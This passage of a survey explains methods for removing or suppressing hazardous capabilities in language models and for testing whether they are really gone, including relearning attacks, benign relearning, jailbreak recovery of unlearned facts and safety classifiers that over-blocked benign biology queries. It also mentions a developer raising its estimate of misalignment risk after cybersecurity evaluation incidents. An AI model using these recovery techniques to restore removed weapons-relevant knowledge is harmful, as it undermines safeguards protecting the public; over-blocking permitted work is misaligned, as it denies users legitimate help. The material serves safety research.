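A gate of this kind determines whether the model should respond. The Nested Least-Privilege Networks that Rauba and colleagues proposed in January 2026 go further and reduce what the model can compute on a given request. They write a weight matrix as a product $BA$ and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$, so that $W(g) = B_g A_g$.

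A small example shows the effect. Take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At full privilege, $g = 2$, the layer uses everything. At $g = 1$ it uses only the first column of $B$ and the first row of $A$:

$$W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

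For the input $(1, 0)$, both matrices give $(2, 4)$, so lowering the privilege doesn't change the output. For the input $(1, -2)$, the full matrix gives $(-2, 2)$ and the reduced one gives $(0, 0)$. At $g = 1$ every output is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so no input can make the layer produce $(-2, 2)$. If wanted requests produced inputs like the first and unwanted requests produced inputs like the second, this setting would block the unwanted requests without affecting the wanted ones.

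Rauba and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a single rank to match a particular capability in a real network. Reducing the rank of a finished model's matrices also ruins its performance, because the model was not trained to work at lower ranks. They therefore train it further, optimising it at each step for both the full rank and one lower rank chosen at random.

To suppress a chosen subject, Rauba and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reduced one matrix at a time. Most reductions barely changed its scores in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics, but a few lowered some subjects' scores much more than others. An automated search then combined up to nine reductions. It rewarded low scores on the target subjects and high scores on the rest, with a heavy penalty if any subject worth keeping lost more than one percentage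 point. The search found some settings that suppressed only chemistry and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology. They report no degradation in the other subjects.

This shows that selective suppression is possible in a very small model on multiple-choice questions. It is weak evidence about whether the method could keep a large model from helping with a chemical weapon while still letting it help with chemistry homework.

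Another experiment tested whether the reduced model still worked out the answer internally. Pythia-1B had to say whether a string of brackets was balanced. When the model was prompted to refuse and write a poem about the moon, its accuracy fell to near chance, but at high privilege a probe could still read the right answer from its activations. At very low privilege the probe failed too. The model therefore still computed the answer when it refused, but stopped doing so at very low privilege, at least in a form that a simple probe could detect.

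Raising $g$ to its maximum restores the full model as it was after the extra training, which is useful for a company that serves different customers. However, Rauba and colleagues warn that hostile prompts or fine-tuning may recover what a low $g$ suppresses.

Choosing how much privilege to give each request is a further problem. The more adaptive allocators started with low privilege and raised it when the model was uncertain of its answer. On one string-matching task, Pythia-1B reached 89% accuracy this way with an average rank of 291, compared with nearly 100% at the full 2,048. That rule keeps privilege low on easy requests, but it would give a request about nerve agents more privilege because the request is difficult. A safety system would need an allocator that assesses risk or checks who the user is.

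### One model as two products

Anthropic already sells different levels of access to a single model, using safeguards around the model rather than a setting inside it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

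The arrangement began in June with version 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the release relied on safeguards that had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in place of Fable when a query touched certain risky topics. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

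Much of that burden fell on biologists and students. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the safeguards at first blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August, Anthropic announced that it had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that the safeguards' classifiers follow, which cut the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85%. This example illustrates why developers like restrictions they can reverse. If Anthropic had erased the model's biology knowledge, it would have had to teach the model again, and it would have needed a second model for its biomedical customers.

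Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, reports that the classifiers still block some benign uses and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The jailbreak finding is encouraging, but it covers only people who reach the model through Anthropic's service. In the same document, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable's weights contain that ability as much as Mythos's do, so the protection depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure.

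These safeguards also mainly target user requests, but a model can cause harm that no user requested. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave. A classifier that blocks hacking requests does not remove the hacking skill that a misbehaving model could use unprompted.

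## The case for never teaching the unwanted capabilities

A classifier leaves the hacking skill in the model, and removing the skill afterwards may not be feasible. Bruce Lee led the experiment, described earlier, in which a model quickly relearned its suppressed Korean. In a later essay on that work, he argued that robustly removing a capability from a finished model with little compute is probably impossible. He thinks the approaches that work are never teaching the model the capability, or damaging the network so badly that the structure behind the capability no longer exists.

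Lee reasons that training keeps whatever weights help predict text, and that these weights each support many abilities. No separate part of the network handles virology, so removing it means rebuilding much of what the network has learned. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so a short fine-tuning run can restore the ability by reconnecting the surviving structure to the model's outputs.

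On this account, the developer must damage the network to remove its virology capability, but damaging it by a fixed percentage does not guarantee removal. Lee expects the amount needed to depend on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability itself. The developer must then restore the wanted abilities, which Lee does by distillation into a fresh network, and use a relearning attack to check that the unwanted one does not come back quickly.

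Lee has no proof of this and relies on his own experiments and the poor record of existing methods. He makes an exception for future networks that are sparse and interpretable enough to take apart, and he accepts that suppression may be enough against weaker threats. But if he is right about stronger threats, developers should act during pretraining, before the structure exists.

### Filtering out documents

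The simplest way to keep a model from learning a capability is to delete the documents that teach it from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It first used another language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. The stronger of its two filters deleted every training document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weaker filter sent suspect documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute that training did.

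The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they scored at chance when they had to judge possible answers without seeing them listed as options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored higher than an unfiltered model with circuit breakers, so filtering was not clearly the better defence against someone who could only send prompts.

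Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better than circuit breakers did. EleutherAI trained the models on the kind of material it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also disabled the circuit breakers, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

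### Filtering out single words

A document filter must either delete a whole article to remove one bad paragraph or keep the paragraph to save the article. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up some basic French from English pages with only occasional French phrases.

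Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, so it could pick out "insert the catheter" and leave the rest of the page. They tested two methods. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

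Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not fall. When answering common health questions in their own words, they used medical vocabulary but almost always wrongly. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

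### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times on medical text in their largest models, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. To calculate it, they first measured how the loss of unfiltered models on medical text falls as training compute increases. Call this curve $L_0(C)$. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has a loss of $\ell$ on the same text, its slowdown is

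$$S = \frac{C}{L_0^{-1}(\ell)}$$

The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

The figure is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose that ten times more compute reduces the loss by 10%. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then mean that the filtered model's loss was about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's. That is a big difference, but it does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the original compute to restore the knowledge. The filtered model already has knowledge of English, chemistry and biology, so the attacker only has to add the medical knowledge.

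The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend for virology in models of up to five billion parameters. This suggests that filtering will keep working as models get larger, at least over the sizes tested. But the trend compares filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a sufficiently large filtered model could still be a concern.

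### The price of teaching it back

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed about 13 times as much medical text to catch up as the RMU model did. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and only 1.5 for document filtering. That is far below the lead that EleutherAI's document filter had over circuit breakers, so the advantage of filtering probably depends a lot on the filter, the subject and the unlearning method it is compared with.

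Filtering can make a capability many times more expensive to restore and still leave the cost low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text could reverse EleutherAI's filter for less than $100 of computing time.

They ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. As intended, the filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size when tested on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

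Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld. Even at the largest size, less than $80 of computing time brought average performance back to that of the unfiltered model. This took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. But the cost rose with model size, and they think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

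These results limit how much protection narrowing can provide. A filtered model shows what perfect erasure would achieve, so if teaching it the missing knowledge costs $80, restoring that knowledge to a finished model after perfect erasure would also cost about $80.

The attacker's main difficulty may be finding the data. EleutherAI notes that the test questions and document collections it used, which cover biology and other hazardous fields, cost more than $200,000 to make, and thinks a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is scattered or needs an expert to select, because an attacker would struggle to collect the text to teach it back. It should work worst where an attacker can download a ready-made dataset.

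### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A filter also has to find nearly all of the text that teaches the unwanted capability. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by deleting more text and training larger models, but they worry that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

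Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model read everything and try to confine the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network, which they delete after training. Their method is called selective gradient masking. In one experiment they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words) and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. Let $\theta_f$ be the weights of these reserved parts and $\theta_r$ all the other weights. Training then depends on the label of the text:

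- On text with a biology label, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only $\theta_f$.
- On text with a label for another subject, the reserved weights are zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- On text with no label, training proceeds normally and can change all the weights.

In simplified form, with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, a biology example produces the update

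$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

At the end, Shilov and colleagues set $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

The advantage over filtering comes from how the method handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have become good at biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have kept what it learned from all of it. Leakage into the remaining weights also fell as the models grew from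 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained with the method took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning took 325 steps with a filter that removed only biology, and 50 with RMU. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%. These models are very small, though, and biology made up almost 4% of their training text, probably far more than the share of dangerous material in a real training set.

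### Natively unlearnable models

Shilov and colleagues have to choose one subject before training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) wanted to be able to remove any of about six million Wikipedia articles from a one-billion-parameter model. Reserving separate neurons for each article would make the network too large, so they gave each article a different combination of neurons from a shared pool.

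Each layer has 500 "backbone" neurons, which are always active, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determines a pseudo-random choice of 100 sinks per layer, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that article. Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per layer ($100 \times 100 / 8000$).

Training doesn't specify where the network should store each fact. The backbone receives updates from every article, and these interfere with one another. An article's sinks receive far fewer conflicting updates, so they learn facts unique to that article before the backbone does. After that, learning those facts in the backbone too would barely improve the network's predictions. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the backbone because updates from each article reinforce them there.

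To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article, the best available standard. For each fact, they divided the probability the model gave to the correct answer by the average probability it gave to plausible wrong ones, adjusting for length. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact.

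The two models matched closely. Both lost the facts that appeared only in the missing article and kept those that other articles also contained. Two conventional unlearning methods destroyed related knowledge from other articles about as fast as they removed the target. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned Harry Potter about as slowly as one never trained on the books, whereas fine-tuning undid a conventional unlearning method within ten steps.

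When a publisher wants an article removed from a model, the right goal is to match a model retrained without that article. Meeting this goal is less reassuring for dangerous knowledge, because both the unlearned model and the retrained one could still infer some of the article's facts from other text.

The sinks also pose a security problem. Ghosal and colleagues switched them off for these tests but left them in the model, so anyone with the full weights could switch them on again. A developer publishing the model would have to zero those neurons permanently, which the design allows. It remains unclear how to post-train such a model without damaging the separation, or how to remove something that does not correspond to a source defined before training.

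### Fitting the model to each deployment

A developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway can add one filter with little extra work. The company with the Python model would find filtering harder if it started from a model that somebody else had trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that data curation requires large datasets, a lot of compute and access to the training pipeline.

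Even a large developer gets only one set of capabilities from each training run on filtered data. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer that wanted one version with advanced virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another without it would have to train them separately.

Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM to avoid this cost. They add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, and mostly train it on text about that subject. If $E_1$ is the general part of the layer and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the output is

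$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_1$ is always 1 and each other $m_i$ is 1 if the customer may use that module and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules allow sixteen combinations. For the five combinations they compared with filtering, the results were similar for a fifth of the training compute. When half the data had no labels, GRAM removed capabilities better than filtering did.

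Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning, but they used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with EleutherAI's 305 million. They have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

Sixteen combinations would help a developer decide which users get a model with virology knowledge, but they would not produce a model limited to Python, because someone must name and label each removable subject before training. All these methods are therefore active scoping. Passive scoping during pretraining would mean training on Python alone, which might produce a model that programs badly.

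Choosing which subjects to filter before training also leaves gaps. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld data on only some families of viruses, performance on other families barely changed, so a filter that misses a family gives little protection against it. If a developer discovers a new danger after training, it has to pretrain again or try to remove the capability from the finished model. Filtering out too much is easier to correct, since Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add filtered knowledge back fairly efficiently. This is a reason to leave out doubtful material at first.

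Some unwanted behaviour may not depend on particular documents. EleutherAI found that filtering toxic text did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning, and suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies such as toxicity. If so, filtering would be a poor way to stop a model from being deceptive.

### Can an ignorant model still refuse?

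The earlier objection that a model needs to understand harm to avoid it applies especially to a model that never learned about the harm. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds almost equally often.

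The researchers think the first model only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train a filtered model to refuse everything in a removed field, but not to separate the safe questions in that field from the dangerous ones.

### Learning from the context

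A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. EleutherAI showed this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, which it wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but when EleutherAI combined fine-tuning with access to them, every defence it tried failed.

The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mainly shows that the models could find an answer in a short text, not that they could help someone through a failed experiment.

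Rathi and Radford also hope that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length, which a monitor could notice. One reply in a forum discussion of GRAM said that a user might have to supply millions of tokens to teach a model enough virology in its context, and that the developer of a closed model could monitor those tokens. Neither protection exists when someone runs the model on their own computer.

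## How to tell a lost capability from a hidden one

A company that narrows a finished model starts with a network that did learn the unwanted skills, so it has to test whether they are gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what "gone" would mean for a single fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, the model had learned that year instead, and the developer had then applied the same unlearning method. If the method truly removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years the model had learned. In symbols,

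$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning method, and $I$ the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers try to bring the fact back. If they succeed without supplying the fact themselves, the model still had it. If they fail, the fact may be gone or they may have tried the wrong method, so failure doesn't prove that the capability was removed.

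### Why a low score is not enough

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that had unlearned some facts with one that had never learned them. The study used a Llama model with one billion parameters and TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One copy of the model learned about all the authors and then unlearned some of them with RMU, while another copy never learned about those authors. On a 0-to-1 measure of how readily a model reproduces the answers about those authors, the first copy scored 0.11 and the second 0.06.

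Chen and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned both models on a mixture of forgotten and retained material. The first model's score rose to 0.74, while the second's reached only 0.07. The same training taught the second model almost nothing, so most of what the first model regained must have been there already.

Scores also depend on how testers read the answer. In a multiple-choice test, they can check which letter or which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned several unlearned models and tested them on biology questions both ways. The models tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by answer text, especially if the unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the forgotten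 answers less likely. A developer could therefore report either success or failure for the same model. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing results for every format, including free-form answers, which are what most users will see.

A low score can also mean that the model is broken. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project that stress-tested 12 unlearning metrics on about 400 models, discarded any model whose general usefulness had fallen by more than 20%. It then checked the metrics by retraining the models and by quantising them, which means storing their weights less precisely.

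### Changing the prompt

The easiest test is to ask again in a different way, by rewording the question, translating it or adding a jailbreak. Deeb and Roger cite research in which changing the question format was enough to recover facts from a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. Recovering a capability shows that it was hidden, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is lost. RMU, for example, withstood many automated attacks before other researchers got past it with prompts they wrote by hand.

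An automated search can also find a string of text that improves the model's answers when placed before every question. Feng and colleagues argue that such a string might contain the answers. In one earlier test, a 100-token string raised accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions to nearly 55%. Each answer takes two bits to specify, so specifying 55% of them takes

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

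A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so there is just enough room.

That doesn't show that the string contained the answers. The search used fewer than ten of the questions, and it is hard to see how it could have learned the answers to the rest unless they came from the model. But Feng and colleagues showed that a string can carry information from one model to another. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, searched for a string that worked well on it, and gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is a reason to distrust long optimised prompts, particularly if the search had access to a model that knew the answers.

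A short prompt is less likely than a long one to supply the text it is meant to recover. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. If an eight-token prompt produces a 40-token sentence, the ratio is five, and the sentence probably came from the model rather than the prompt. Feng and colleagues suggest counting unlearning as a failure if this kind of measure shows that the model still has a text memorised. But a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

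### Reading the activations

A probe may find an answer in a model's activations even when the model doesn't output it, as in the bracket experiment described earlier. If a simple probe succeeds, the model is probably still computing the answer.

Probes can miss knowledge that is in the weights but not active when the probe runs. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks still work on them. This makes sense, because RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads for the forgotten subject, but may leave the weights that produced the original activations mostly intact. Probes can also give false alarms, since a powerful enough probe could learn to solve the problem itself.

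### Teaching the same material again

A relearning attack changes the weights. To test whether the Python model has lost its cooking skills, a researcher could fine-tune it on some recipes and measure at intervals how well it predicts other recipes. If its performance rises very quickly, the model probably still had the skills.

The result depends heavily on the training settings. An attack with too low a learning rate may leave the suppression in place, and one with too high a rate may damage the model. Lee and colleagues therefore attacked each model at several learning rates and, for each number of training steps, used the strongest recovery that any of those rates produced.

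Trying many fine-tuning settings is especially important when testing methods designed to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, one such method, using an unusually wide range of learning rates and training lengths. They eventually got it to the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning. A developer who had tried only a few settings might have thought the protection worked.

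Recovery time is hard to interpret by itself. If the Python model regains its cooking ability after 200 steps of retraining on recipes, the ability may have been hidden, or the model may have relearned it from the recipes. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) partly addresses this by retraining on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing on the rest. It also retrains on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. In each case, it takes the worst result over three learning rates. But holding out part of the forget set helps only if the held-out answers can't be inferred from the part used for training.

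### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger chose facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, which they split into five groups of 157. They then retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth.

Knowing when one event happened doesn't tell you when an unrelated one did. If retraining a model on four groups of events restores its knowledge of the fifth, the retraining can't have taught it the missing years, so it must have undone something that was keeping the model from using what it knew. The design therefore separates recovery from new learning, and it lets researchers train for much longer than they could on material containing the answers.

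Deeb and Roger measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts}}$$

with both models retrained on the other four groups first. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. On facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. They applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

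The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge a model has recovered, because a model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 80%, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

In the first of two checks, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on random birthdays of invented people, which it had never seen. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining taught it little or nothing about them.

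The second check used a model that certainly still had the information. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was 82% on others from the same collection. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The method can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, although this was an artificial case.

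When the model instead learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning before unlearning them, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, close to what guessing would give. Facts added late in training may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which tests facts about invented authors that a model learns only in fine-tuning, will make unlearning look more robust than it is.

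The design has limits that affect narrowing. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not release the others. The design also doesn't suit skills such as coding, which Deeb and Roger give as an example because it would be hard to divide into parts that don't help with one another.

### Harmless material that brings text back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a model can recover forgotten text after training on harmless material that does not contain it. They call this benign relearning. In one experiment, they made a Llama 2 model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. They retrained it on general facts about the main characters that GPT-4 had written without using text from the excerpt. They then gave it the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages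 and compared its continuations with the book.

Researchers scored the overlap between a model's output and an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that had memorised the excerpt scored 0.84. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly at predicting the text it should forget, lowered this to 0.19, and retraining raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the score was 0.03 before retraining and 0.72 after. With three other methods, it recovered only to between 0.44 and 0.53. Retraining on general facts about Harry and Ron could not have taught the model the novel's exact wording.

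Hu and colleagues used lists of first names to explore why this happens. They made a model memorise lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on only the beginnings of the lists, stopping at "Anthony", so the retraining text never included "Mark". The table shows how often the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" once retrained.

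| Length of retraining | Pair seen once | Pair seen 3 times | Pair seen 5 times | Pair seen 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the association between them in place. Once "Anthony" came back, "Mark" often followed. The association was easier to revive if the model had seen the pair more often, so dangerous knowledge that many documents repeat may also be easier to revive.

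Longer retraining can recover less. In a TOFU experiment on recovering the titles of forgotten books, success fell after about 40 steps. A researcher who measured only at the end would have underestimated how much knowledge remained in the model.

### Same subject or same form?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of the retraining text matters less for restoring removed knowledge than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded. BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the test on a Harry Potter novel, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

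They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this on TOFU. The model had learned some authors' full names as answers to questions like "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" and then had to forget them. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions in the same wording about different authors' full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while retraining on the second quickly restored them.

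Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the answer's stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") from the name itself. Unlearning mostly suppressed the phrasing, and when retraining restored it, the name came back too. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the model suppress the names themselves, and after 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining no longer brought them back.

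A tester should therefore include harmless material that shares the forget set's form, not just its subject. A customer who fine-tunes a narrowed model on their own questions and answers could also accidentally restore an unwanted capability, and a provider screening the data by subject would see nothing wrong.

### When the test teaches the model

Feng and colleagues warn that a relearning test can create the knowledge it is meant to detect. They trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The questions must contain patterns that help with guessing. An author's name may hint at a birthplace, or the correct options may share a recognisable style.

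This makes small recoveries on TOFU harder to interpret. It is less likely to explain the recovery of a novel's exact wording, or of the years in Deeb and Roger's experiment, where accuracy returned close to its original level. One precaution is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge, and count only what the unlearned model recovers beyond that model's result.

### Comparing with a filtered-data baseline

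The best control is a model of the same design as the narrowed one, trained from scratch on data filtered to exclude the skill. If both models then learn the skill at the same rate, the narrowed one retained nothing that helps it do so. Lee and colleagues could train such a control in their Korean experiment because their models had only 100 million parameters.

They turn the comparison into a score that also includes a model whose unwanted skill is merely suppressed. All three models go through the same relearning attack. If $P$ is performance on the unwanted skill afterwards, the score is

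$$R = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the method did no better than suppression, and 1 means that it did as well as filtering. Take an invented case in which the suppressed model recovers to 80% accuracy, the filtered one learns the skill to 50%, and the model under test reaches 65%:

$$R = \frac{65 - 80}{50 - 80} = \frac{-15}{-30} = 0.5$$

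The method has closed half the gap between suppression and never having learned the skill.

The score depends on which suppression method a researcher uses for comparison. If a weaker one had let its model recover to 90%, the same method would have scored $25/40$, or about 0.63. The score also becomes unstable when suppression and filtering give similar results. If their models recovered to 52% and 50%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the method would change its score by 0.5. With enough fine-tuning, all three models will learn the skill and the gap will shrink, so the score means little unless the researcher reports how much training the attack used. The score also doesn't show whether the method kept the wanted skills.

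Scores can exceed 1, and they may not carry over from one dataset to another. In *UNO* (2025), relearning attacks on image generators used 20 examples and 50 training steps. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten class less often than a model retrained without that class, but on photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model produced it more often.

The main difficulty is that pretraining a large model a second time just to check its narrowing is too expensive. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that invented data such as TOFU's makes a retrained baseline available, since the researchers add the facts themselves. But facts learned after pretraining may be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger's held-out test is probably the best affordable option for facts from pretraining. For skills from pretraining, the best evidence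 comes from small models that researchers can afford to train twice.

### Predicting the result from the weights

Relearning attacks take many training runs, so a measure that predicts their outcome would be useful. One proposal is to measure how far unlearning moved the weights, on the theory that a larger change is harder to reverse. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that which weights moved matters more than how far they moved. Random damage can move the weights a long way without removing any particular capability.

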